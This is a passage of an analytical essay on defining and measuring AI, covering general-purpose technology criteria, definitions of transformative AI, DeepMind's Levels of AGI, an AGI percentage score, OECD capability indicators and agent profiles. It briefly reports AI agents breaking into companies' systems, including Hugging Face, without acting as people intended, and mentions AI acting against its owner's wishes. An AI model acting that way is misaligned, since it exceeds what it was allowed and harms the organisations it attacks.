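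Early productivity figures are poor evidence for or against AI, because a technology may look bad while firms are spending money on it, whether or not it will eventually succeed. The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology is also hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any disappointing figure as the bottom of the productivity J-curve. They would need to say how long the dip can last, and the history of computing suggests it could be very long. According to *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later.

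### Does AI meet the criteria?

Researchers have already looked for evidence on each criterion. Many of them study generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Researchers often use job postings to measure how broadly AI is used, because postings show which employers want workers with AI skills. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used postings to compare emerging technologies and concluded that machine learning and related data-science tools were relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova drew a less favourable conclusion about AI's status as a general-purpose technology from American postings in 2019. Employers in all 20 sectors they list wanted AI skills, but the share of postings ranged from 0.1% in construction to only 2.4% in the information sector, which includes software.

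The shares are now much higher. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of postings in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021, while the average across all sectors was 7%. The two sets of figures probably define AI skills differently, since a jump from 2.4% to 10% in two years would be surprising, so we can't measure growth by subtracting one from the other. In both, though, AI has reached many sectors but is heavily concentrated in one. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe this as the difference between having many uses and being widely used, and a general-purpose technology needs both.

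Another approach is to ask which tasks AI could speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), where the second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks that make up American jobs. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. With only a simple chat interface, about 1.8% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. Including software already built or likely to be built on top of the models raised the share to just over 46%, so most of the potential depends on complementary inventions. These figures estimate potential rather than actual use, and Baily and colleagues cite a 2026 warning that such measures are highly sensitive to their assumptions.

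AI meets the criterion of continuing improvement most easily, though test scores aren't the right evidence. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only if people get more from the same inputs, so a better model that costs ten times as much to train may not be an economic improvement. They therefore look at costs. Through 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion operations per second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of nearly 60.

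Complementary invention is harder to measure. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) identified AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019 in four ways: keywords, citations of scientific papers, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) method, and the US patent office's method. They measured how fast each of the four groups of patents grew, how varied the later patents citing it were, and how many other technology fields its own patents belonged to.

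All four groups of patents looked like a general-purpose technology, but they differed greatly in size and content. The keyword method found 54,000 patents, while the American patent office's method found 595,000. Of the 732,000 patents that at least one method counted as AI, only 1.37%, or about 10,000, appeared in all four groups. In recent years, AI patenting slowed down in two of the groups and accelerated in the other two.

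All four collections of patents pass the test despite their differences. This may be strong evidence, since the conclusion doesn't depend on how one defines AI, or it may mean that the test is easy to pass. The result is impressive only if most other technologies fail. The patents also predate ChatGPT, so they are evidence about machine learning in general but offer little about today's models.

Baily and colleagues have newer data, but their argument from patents is weak. They report that an index of AI-related patents began to climb in 2018, soon after Google researchers published the design behind modern language models, and quickly settled 50% higher. The American patent office usually takes about two years to grant a patent, so inventors must have applied for many of these patents before the design came out.

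Their examples of complementary inventions are more persuasive. They include ChatGPT, programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, agents that handle medical paperwork, and software that connects AI to robots. But many of these come from AI developers or large software companies, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion is about invention in the sectors that use the technology. A hospital that found a new way to organise its wards around AI would be better evidence than a new OpenAI product.

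In a 2025 OECD review, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu conclude that generative AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology and has "considerable potential to qualify" as one. They expect the largest gains to come from the inventions it prompts. Baily and colleagues also write about its potential. This caution is sensible. AI clearly keeps improving and has many uses, but its use is still uneven and many of the complementary inventions have yet to appear.

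### Is AI a large technical system instead?

Vannuccini and Prytkova think that calling AI a general-purpose technology is premature and will probably turn out to be wrong. Their main objection is that AI is a combination of algorithms, computing power and data, not a single component that other industries can plug into their products. Each of the three has its own companies, rules and pace of change.

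Different users also push for improvements in different parts of the technology. A company that makes self-driving cars needs very accurate algorithms and chips that use little battery power. A drug company needs algorithms that can explain their results, and medical data that it may lawfully use. Better algorithms won't help the drug company much if it can't get the data. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop has one technology at the centre and many users around it, but Vannuccini and Prytkova see a network in which several suppliers and many users all affect one another.

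Rather than a general-purpose technology, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term from the history of technology for networks such as railways, telephone systems and electricity supply. Historians of these systems study "system builders", the people and companies that fit the parts together, and "reverse salients", the parts that have fallen behind and hold back the rest. They also describe how a system gains "momentum" as it grows, until it is very hard to redirect. Vannuccini and Prytkova's examples of reverse salients in AI included the standard design of chips, which did not suit AI well, and the unsettled ownership of data.

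Some of Vannuccini and Prytkova's evidence is out of date. In the 2017 survey they use, no AI technology had reached 3% of American firms, but a different survey that Baily and colleagues cite found roughly 17% using AI in March 2026. Vannuccini and Prytkova also argued that AI's delays came mainly from its suppliers, who had to collect data before they could sell anything. Customers can now use a general model without collecting training data, so more of the delay comes from users needing to reorganise, as it did with electric motors.

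Another of their tests, that a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes, is too strict. They say AI fails it because firms could go back to their older software or to human workers. But steam engines competed with waterwheels for much of the nineteenth century, and a factory owner using electricity in 1900 could have gone back to steam. The test would therefore have disqualified steam and electricity, two of the most famous general-purpose technologies, at a similar stage.

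A more basic difficulty is that electricity is a standard example of both categories. The two descriptions don't conflict, because one is about how people use electricity and the other is about how it reaches them. AI can also be both. The objection is still useful because someone who thinks only about uses can easily overlook infrastructure such as power stations. *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024) presents a later version of the argument, which compares AI with the internet, also among the 24.

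The two descriptions lead to different policies. If the problem is that developers and users each ignore the other's gains, a government can subsidise invention or buy AI products itself. If AI is a large technical system, general subsidies may be wasted because the system moves only as fast as its slowest part, which officials should find first. For example, if hospitals can't use AI because nobody has settled who may share patients' records, paying them to buy more AI will achieve little, but a law on medical data might help a lot.

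Vannuccini and Prytkova also want governments to stop a few companies from controlling the chips, data and algorithms, and to support common standards and alternative designs before the system gains too much momentum. A government that sees AI only as a general-purpose technology could make this concentration of control worse. Hötte and colleagues found AI patents concentrated in a few firms whichever definition they used, and warn that public money may strengthen those firms unless competition policy accompanies it.

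### When AI does the inventing

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is also an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope, because it makes research more efficient. For example, it can fill gaps in imperfect telescope images or help to design products. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. The number rose suddenly to this level, but it is still a small share of listed companies, and these mentions don't show that the companies have discovered anything.

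Vannuccini and Prytkova also reject the general-purpose label because, they argue, AI takes part in invention, while other general-purpose technologies make it more rewarding. But computers take part in invention too, for example when engineers use them to design aircraft. A technology can therefore be both a general-purpose technology and a research tool.

The comparison with electricity would weaken if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, users' demand gives developers a reason to keep improving the technology, but AI progress would then depend less on what users had done with the last version. An earlier OECD paper, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), treats AI as a potential general-purpose technology but describes its capacity for autonomy and self-improvement as unique.

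The comparison would weaken further if AI produced the complementary inventions itself. Electrification was slow partly because people had to work out how to redesign factories. An AI system that could redesign a company's procedures and write the necessary software would shorten this stage, but it wouldn't eliminate every delay. If a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of laboratory experiments, an AI system that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed.

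None of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology concerns labour, so a technology could meet all of them whether it helped workers or replaced them. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as capital, "synthetic labor", infrastructure and a general-purpose technology all at once, without contradiction. After earlier general-purpose technologies, people who lost one kind of work could generally find or learn another that machines could not do. If AI could do every kind of work more cheaply than people, it would still fit the definition, but the earlier cases would be a poor guide to wages or employment.

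### Skills, spending and safety

Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology gives governments a fairly good reason to spend money on skills and on helping firms use AI. The argument also assumes that firms would otherwise spend too little, which is plausible for training. A company that teaches an employee to work with AI pays for the training, but a rival may hire her the following year and get much of the benefit. The same reasoning applies to shared data standards and to experiments in reorganising work that other firms can copy for free.

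The argument for subsidising AI developers is weaker. Developers may still ignore some of their customers' gains, but they aren't short of investment. Baily and colleagues describe a wave of irreversible spending on data centres and power generation, and warn that similar bets have caused substantial damage when they went wrong in the past. A government that wants more benefits from AI would probably do better to help the hospitals in the earlier example than to help the developer.

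Governments shouldn't count on faster growth, even if AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues note that the effects of earlier digital technologies, including older kinds of machine learning, may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to contribute as much as those technologies did just to keep growth at its recent rate.

The criteria for a general-purpose technology don't help to decide how dangerous AI is. Biotechnology and lean production are both on the list of 24, but only biotechnology could cause a pandemic. Nuclear weapons are not on the list because they have so few uses. The criteria also don't distinguish a technology that acts only on instructions from one that might act against its owner's wishes, so they can't be used to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

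The label "general-purpose technology" can even mislead policymakers about misuse. An official who knew only that AI was a general-purpose technology would want as many people as possible to have the best models, preferably with open weights so that people could adapt them. The official would have no reason to make an exception for a model that could help someone design a virus.

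## Degrees of transformation: defining AI by its effects

Electricity and lean production are both general-purpose technologies, but electricity changed people's lives far more. Researchers who want to describe the size of AI's effects therefore use a different term, "transformative AI". They disagree about how large the effects must be for AI to count as transformative, and about whether AI must already have had them.

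### Karnofsky's comparison with two revolutions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) did much to popularise the term "transformative AI", which it defined roughly as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that chose causes partly by how many people they might affect and how deeply. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that someone would develop such AI within 20 years.

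Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers underestimate this threshold, perhaps because they have heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars or the later industrial revolutions. AI that was only as important as electricity would probably not qualify.

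Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of these descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
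- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the description about jobs can be checked before a transition happens, since nobody today knows which technologies historians will credit. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. For example, if AI could do most of the work people did in 2016 but governments banned its use, it would meet the detailed definition without causing a transition.

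### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of transformative AI in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019, final version 2022) and found all of them ambiguous. One, for example, required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what would count as radical. They proposed three criteria instead. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. It is broad if it affects most important aspects of life, and extreme if it is very large for its period.

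| Level | Practically irreversible | Broad | Extreme | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Yes | No | Not required | Effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Yes | Yes | Not required | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Electricity meets the irreversibility criterion because giving it up now would disrupt health care and trade so badly that many people would die. A rise in productivity across the whole economy is one sign of the middle level. The top level requires radical changes in measures of human progress, or the reversal of a trend that people had thought permanent. Karnofsky's threshold corresponds to this top level, so AI that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "transformative" may fall well short of what he means by the word.

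All three levels depend on irreversibility, which is a poor guide to importance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard layout, which almost nobody can now change but which matters very little. Their definition of the lowest level sets no minimum size, but they presumably meant to exclude such cases, since they write elsewhere of extreme effects on an important part of life. They also leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, on the grounds that societies can partly reverse it. That is consistent, but a reversible harm can still be severe while it lasts, so officials shouldn't use the levels to rank problems by urgency.

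The levels do not have to arrive in order either. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and did not directly lead to broader technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that radically transformative AI could also appear without smaller transformations beforehand to signal it. A government that planned to start preparing once AI had become as important as electricity might therefore never get that signal.

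### Definitions by economic growth

Growth rates can make "comparable to the industrial revolution" more precise. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) lists several proposed tests, one of which is growth in real output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial age.

An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over 18 years, it would grow to 1.7 times its original size at the lower rate and more than 110 times at the higher one. The 30% threshold excludes even China's three decades of nearly 10% annual growth, which transformed the country.

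The same three economists later chose a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Growth in total factor productivity, as RAND explains, is the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for extra hours of work and capital. If its historical rate is 1% a year, the new threshold is 3% to 5%, and productivity would double every 14 to 23 years instead of every 70.

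These two measures can give different results, because output also grows when people build more machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that growth in a fully automated economy could approach the rate at which people accumulate computing power, historically 20% to 30% a year. Most of that growth might come from adding computers, which statisticians would count as capital. Such an economy could fail both tests while growing at 25% a year, faster than any large economy in history.

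Official output figures may also miss some effects of AI. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by Coyle and Poquiz on how these figures leave out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If a free AI doctor replaced millions of paid consultations, people might be healthier while measured output fell.

Economists disagree about whether 30% growth is possible. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts models in which automation changes the whole pattern of growth with economist Daron Acemoglu's more modest near-term estimates. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points to falling research productivity in fields such as agriculture and cancer. If researchers have already made the easier discoveries, AI may have to improve a great deal just to stop growth from slowing.

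### Definitions by full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as a set of algorithms that would let machines do every economically valuable task without help and better than people. If people used it, it would fully automate human labour. They quote Karnofsky's definition as though it meant the same thing, but it is much less demanding because it only requires effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, which left most people with jobs.

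Their model makes the difference between helping workers and replacing them precise. It combines human cognitive work, H, with the work of AI to give the economy's total cognitive input, S. One version is:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. The following figures use β = 0.5.

| Work available | S if AI is a tool (ω = −1) | S if AI is a substitute (ω = 1) |
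|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of human work, 1 of AI | 1 | 1 |
| 1 unit of human work, 100 of AI | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| No human work, 100 units of AI | 0 | 50 |

When AI is a tool, adding more of it soon achieves very little because people are the bottleneck, but when it is a substitute, total output hardly depends on people. Growiec and colleagues also describe a transitional stage, in which AI can do some essential tasks alone while others still need people. Even after full automation, the economy needs computers, robots and other equipment, so growth depends on how fast it can build them.

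This definition leads Growiec and colleagues to favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or a basic income financed by taxes on it. In their model, workers keep a stable share of income while AI remains a tool, however much AI there is. After full automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, including computers and robots. Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and share ownership scores more than 0.9.

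Someone who accepted only Karnofsky's definition would have less reason to adopt these policies, since an enormous transition could still leave workers with a large share of income. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* points out that a falling share doesn't always mean lower wages. If workers' share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, total wages would double.

### Different verdicts on the AI of late 2026

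By late 2026, AI agents could find serious software flaws and had broken into real companies' systems. But in September, Growiec and colleagues wrote that AI's economic effects had so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. The verdicts below are judgements about this evidence, and some are less clear-cut than others.

| Definition | Is the AI of late 2026 transformative? | Main reason |
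|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Probably | It could permanently change software security |
| Transformative, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense | Probably in potential, not yet in results | It has very many uses, but no clear economy-wide rise in productivity |
| Radically transformative | Disputed | The answer depends on what today's systems lead to |
| Karnofsky's rough definition | Too early to tell | A transition may have begun unnoticed |
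| Karnofsky's description about jobs | No | Much of the world's work is physical |
| Output growth of 30% a year | No | The world economy is growing far more slowly |
| Productivity growth three to five times the average | Not on the evidence so far | Large effects are still confined to a few uses |
| Full automation | No | People still do essential work |

Two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived, because they define "transformative" differently. The ambiguity can also hide a switch from one meaning to another. For example, someone might use AI's effects on software security to show that AI is "transformative" and then demand policies for a world without jobs.

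AI may be closer to meeting the wage-based version of Karnofsky's description about jobs, because office work tends to pay better than manual work. Estimates of how many tasks are exposed to language models don't show how close AI is, because they count tasks that AI could speed up, while Karnofsky requires AI to do them unaided.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues criticise definitions based on the share of human tasks that AI can do, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs, because people move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of what people did in 1800. Measuring AI against the tasks people did in 2016 is wise because it gives testers a stable target, but history also suggests that AI could reach that target gradually, while people found other work.

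### The case for effects, and the problem of recognising them

Defining AI by its effects avoids the question of what intelligence is. Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems are conscious or think like people, since a government has to deal with mass unemployment whatever the answer. Systems well short of human ability can count as transformative. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that reads scientific papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a dictatorship that uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power. A regulator looking only for a machine that can do everything a person can would miss both.

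The main drawback is that people can observe effects only after they happen. If officials waited for growth of 30% before drafting laws, the economy could double before the laws took effect. Anton Korinek says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" in *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a statement that sixteen Nobel laureates signed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that no single figure marks the boundary, so economists should follow many indicators. Some indicators may move early, such as spending on computing power and long-term interest rates, which can rise if investors expect rapid growth. But *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats investment in AI, its use by firms and the electricity demand of data centres as preconditions for a transformation, not proof of one. A financial bubble could produce much the same early signs. Indicators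 that could distinguish a transformation from a bubble, such as productivity and workers' share of income, tend to move late.

Muehlhauser also suggests that AI's effects may be more or less "locked in" before they are visible, which would complicate defining AI by its effects. This is plausible, but he gives no way to measure lock-in, and people would probably disagree about whether it had happened.

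For some policies, governments don't need to recognise the transformation in advance. Growiec and colleagues discuss a basic income that rises with income from capital. The payment would grow automatically if AI shifted income from workers to owners, and stay modest if AI remained a tool. This kind of adjustment wouldn't work for a harm like an engineered pandemic, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

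Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify AI by its "potential" for change because nobody can be certain of its effects beforehand. This makes it hard to refute the claim that AI is transformative. If AI had achieved little by 2050, someone could still say that the potential was there. They seem to classify past technologies by their actual effects instead. Nuclear weapons appear at the lowest level, even though a nuclear war could permanently change almost every aspect of life, which gives them the potential for radical transformation.

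They could fairly reply that they meant the levels as a vocabulary for discussing possible futures, not as forecasts. The vocabulary has been useful. They named larger language models as a plausible route to broad transformation, and such models are now in wide use, although the large gain in productivity hasn't clearly followed. But if the levels are only a vocabulary, placing AI at one of them is no evidence that it will have the effects that level describes.

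A better answer is to attach a date and a probability, as Karnofsky did. His forecast is still hard to refute, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, but others can compare it with their own estimates and with his record on other questions. Acemoglu is more cautious and, according to *Making AI Inevitable*, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead.

The effects of AI also depend on policy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that whether AI surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. Suppose a government fears explosive growth, restricts the riskiest systems and ends up with growth of 6%. By the 30% definition, its AI was never transformative, and critics would say its fears were unfounded. Yet the slower path might have been the right choice. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work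 by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption can be best for society when harms are uncertain and developers don't bear them in full.

Conditional definitions largely avoid this difficulty. Growiec and colleagues include the words "if implemented", and Convergence Analysis quotes an Epoch AI definition covering AI that would cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Restricting a system doesn't change how these definitions classify it. The definition from Growiec and colleagues is mostly a claim about ability, which researchers can test before anyone deploys the system. Epoch AI's definition still requires predicting what would happen if people used the system widely, and economists disagree about that even when they agree on what the system can do.

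## Levels of capability and profiles of agents

Some researchers grade individual systems instead of AI as a whole, because testers can examine what a system can do before it affects the economy. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known scheme. They suspected that 100 experts would give 100 different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the term usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

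### Performance, breadth and autonomy

The scheme is a grid. Its rows grade a system's performance on tasks compared with people's. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly defined set, from general systems, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
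| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which checks spelling and grammar | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Level 0 covers software without AI, such as a calculator. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

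The grid helps clarify arguments about whether AGI has arrived. Two researchers claimed in 2023 that language models already were AGI, while OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place the first definition at the Emerging level and the second at Virtuoso. Suleyman's idea of a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million fits best at Competent. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what every existing system can do and differ only on which level they call AGI.

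Placing a new system in the grid is harder. A model that reaches the 50th percentile on 85 out of 100 tasks is Competent if the rule requires 80 tasks and Emerging if the rule requires 90. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, and they leave both the share and the list of tasks to later research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that the scheme comes from a laboratory whose own models it would grade.

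The percentiles also require data on how people perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. A rating of "90th percentile" is usually an informed guess until someone gives the same tasks to a good sample of skilled adults.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which starts with a person doing everything and then has five further levels:

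- **Tool:** a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts, such as checking grammar.
- **Consultant:** AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks, for example to summarise documents.
- **Collaborator:** a person and an AI system work together as equals.
- **Expert:** AI drives the work, and a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
- **Agent:** AI works with full autonomy.

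DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates capability and autonomy on separate scales because greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose whether to grant it. A hospital could use the same model to suggest diagnoses to a doctor or to order treatment directly, and might reasonably choose the first even if the model were better than most doctors. Separate scales also make clear who decides what, since a developer decides what abilities to build, while the organisation using the system can decide what needs approval. Anthropic's economic research similarly records "the degree of autonomy afforded to Claude" separately from how successful Claude is. OpenAI's 2024 scale, which Fortune (2024) compared with DeepMind's, has a tier for AI that does the "work of an organization", which mixes ability with the role people give a system.

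Morris and colleagues describe ability as "unlocking" autonomy, which is a little misleading because people can grant autonomy before a system is good enough to use it safely. They thought full autonomy would probably become practical only with a Virtuoso or Superhuman general system. Their definition of full autonomy also assumes that the system acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 met neither condition.

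### A percentage score for AGI

The assessment that scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their measure of this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human abilities tend to be correlated.

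One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities and form ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, which is meant to reward breadth.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
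| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. A system that scored 10 in nine domains and 0 in storing memories would total 90%, but it would start each day with no memory of the job. Adding up the scores assumes that strength in one domain compensates for weakness in another, which is false for many jobs.

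A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would penalise weaknesses more. But a single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0 despite the large improvement between them. No single number can show both how much a system has improved and whether it still has a severe weakness.

The weights are also debatable. The psychological theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains. If they counted them as one domain and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61%. That is a small change, but an employer who needed a translator might choose weights that changed the result much more.

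The total is a poor basis for forecasts too. A straight line through the two models' scores, which are 30 points and 29 months apart, would reach 100% in early 2029. But three domains did not improve at all, and the mathematics score had already reached its maximum. The scores are also becoming outdated. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November 2026, still used the 2025 figures, although developers had released much stronger models by then.

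### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps its grades separate. It developed its AI Capability Indicators over five years with more than 50 experts and published a trial version in June 2025. The indicators cover nine human abilities. Six are mainly mental: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (together with awareness of one's own thinking), and a combined scale for memory, learning and knowledge. The other three are vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence, so the OECD, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, includes physical skills.

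Each ability has five levels, from very basic functions at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5, as Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* explains. To reach a level, a system has to perform accurately and consistently, so one impressive demonstration is not enough. For language, the OECD sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers commonly test and matched the results to its scale. But the OECD accepts that the advanced levels, which matter most for deciding whether AI has caught up with people, often lack good tests.

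In 2026, the OECD used the indicators to compare AI's abilities with those that different occupations require. A smaller gap means an occupation is more exposed to AI. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs had the smallest total gap, followed by production, and food preparation and serving. The result for food jobs is surprising, since few robots could cope with a busy kitchen. If the total adds up the gaps for separate abilities, as its name suggests, a job that requires little of most abilities can look exposed even when AI fails at the one it most depends on. The OECD warns that the measure doesn't predict job losses, and OECD (2026) notes that the effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms reorganise.

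### Four dimensions for agents

All these schemes compare a system's abilities with a person's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead describes what kind of agent a system is once it is deployed. It derives four dimensions from seven computer science definitions of AI agents and grades each dimension from 0 to 5. The following table paraphrases three of these dimensions.

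| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a longer series of actions | Masters a family of related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works in several different fields |
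| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Sets its own goals without limit | Can do every human mental task |

The remaining dimension, efficacy, is an agent's power to change its surroundings. It combines the size of the agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent that only observes gets 0. For other agents, the grades amount to the sum of two scores. Effects score 1 if they are minor, 2 if they are substantial and 3 if the agent has near-total control. The environment adds 0 if it is a simulation, 1 if people carry out what the agent suggests and 2 if the agent acts on the physical world. An agent with minor physical effects therefore gets 3, the same as one with complete control of a video game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these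 weights may need adjusting.

They profile four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles show why a ranking by ability is a poor guide to danger. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso in DeepMind's grid, but its failures can only lose games of Go. The car can kill someone, although it is less general than ChatGPT-3.5.

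The two generality scales also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues set a minimum standard of performance across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count how many kinds of task an agent masters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too crude, because a driverless car and a chess program are both narrow but not equally so. Their scale is an improvement, but they don't define how well an agent must do a task to have mastered it, which Morris and colleagues try to do in DeepMind's grid.

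Some of the grades look doubtful even by the framework's own criteria. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a goal is complex enough. They credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its simulated environment, which would suggest an efficacy of 3, but give it 1 because the rules of Go limit what it can affect. Other raters could easily differ by a grade or two.

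### Anthropic's automation levels

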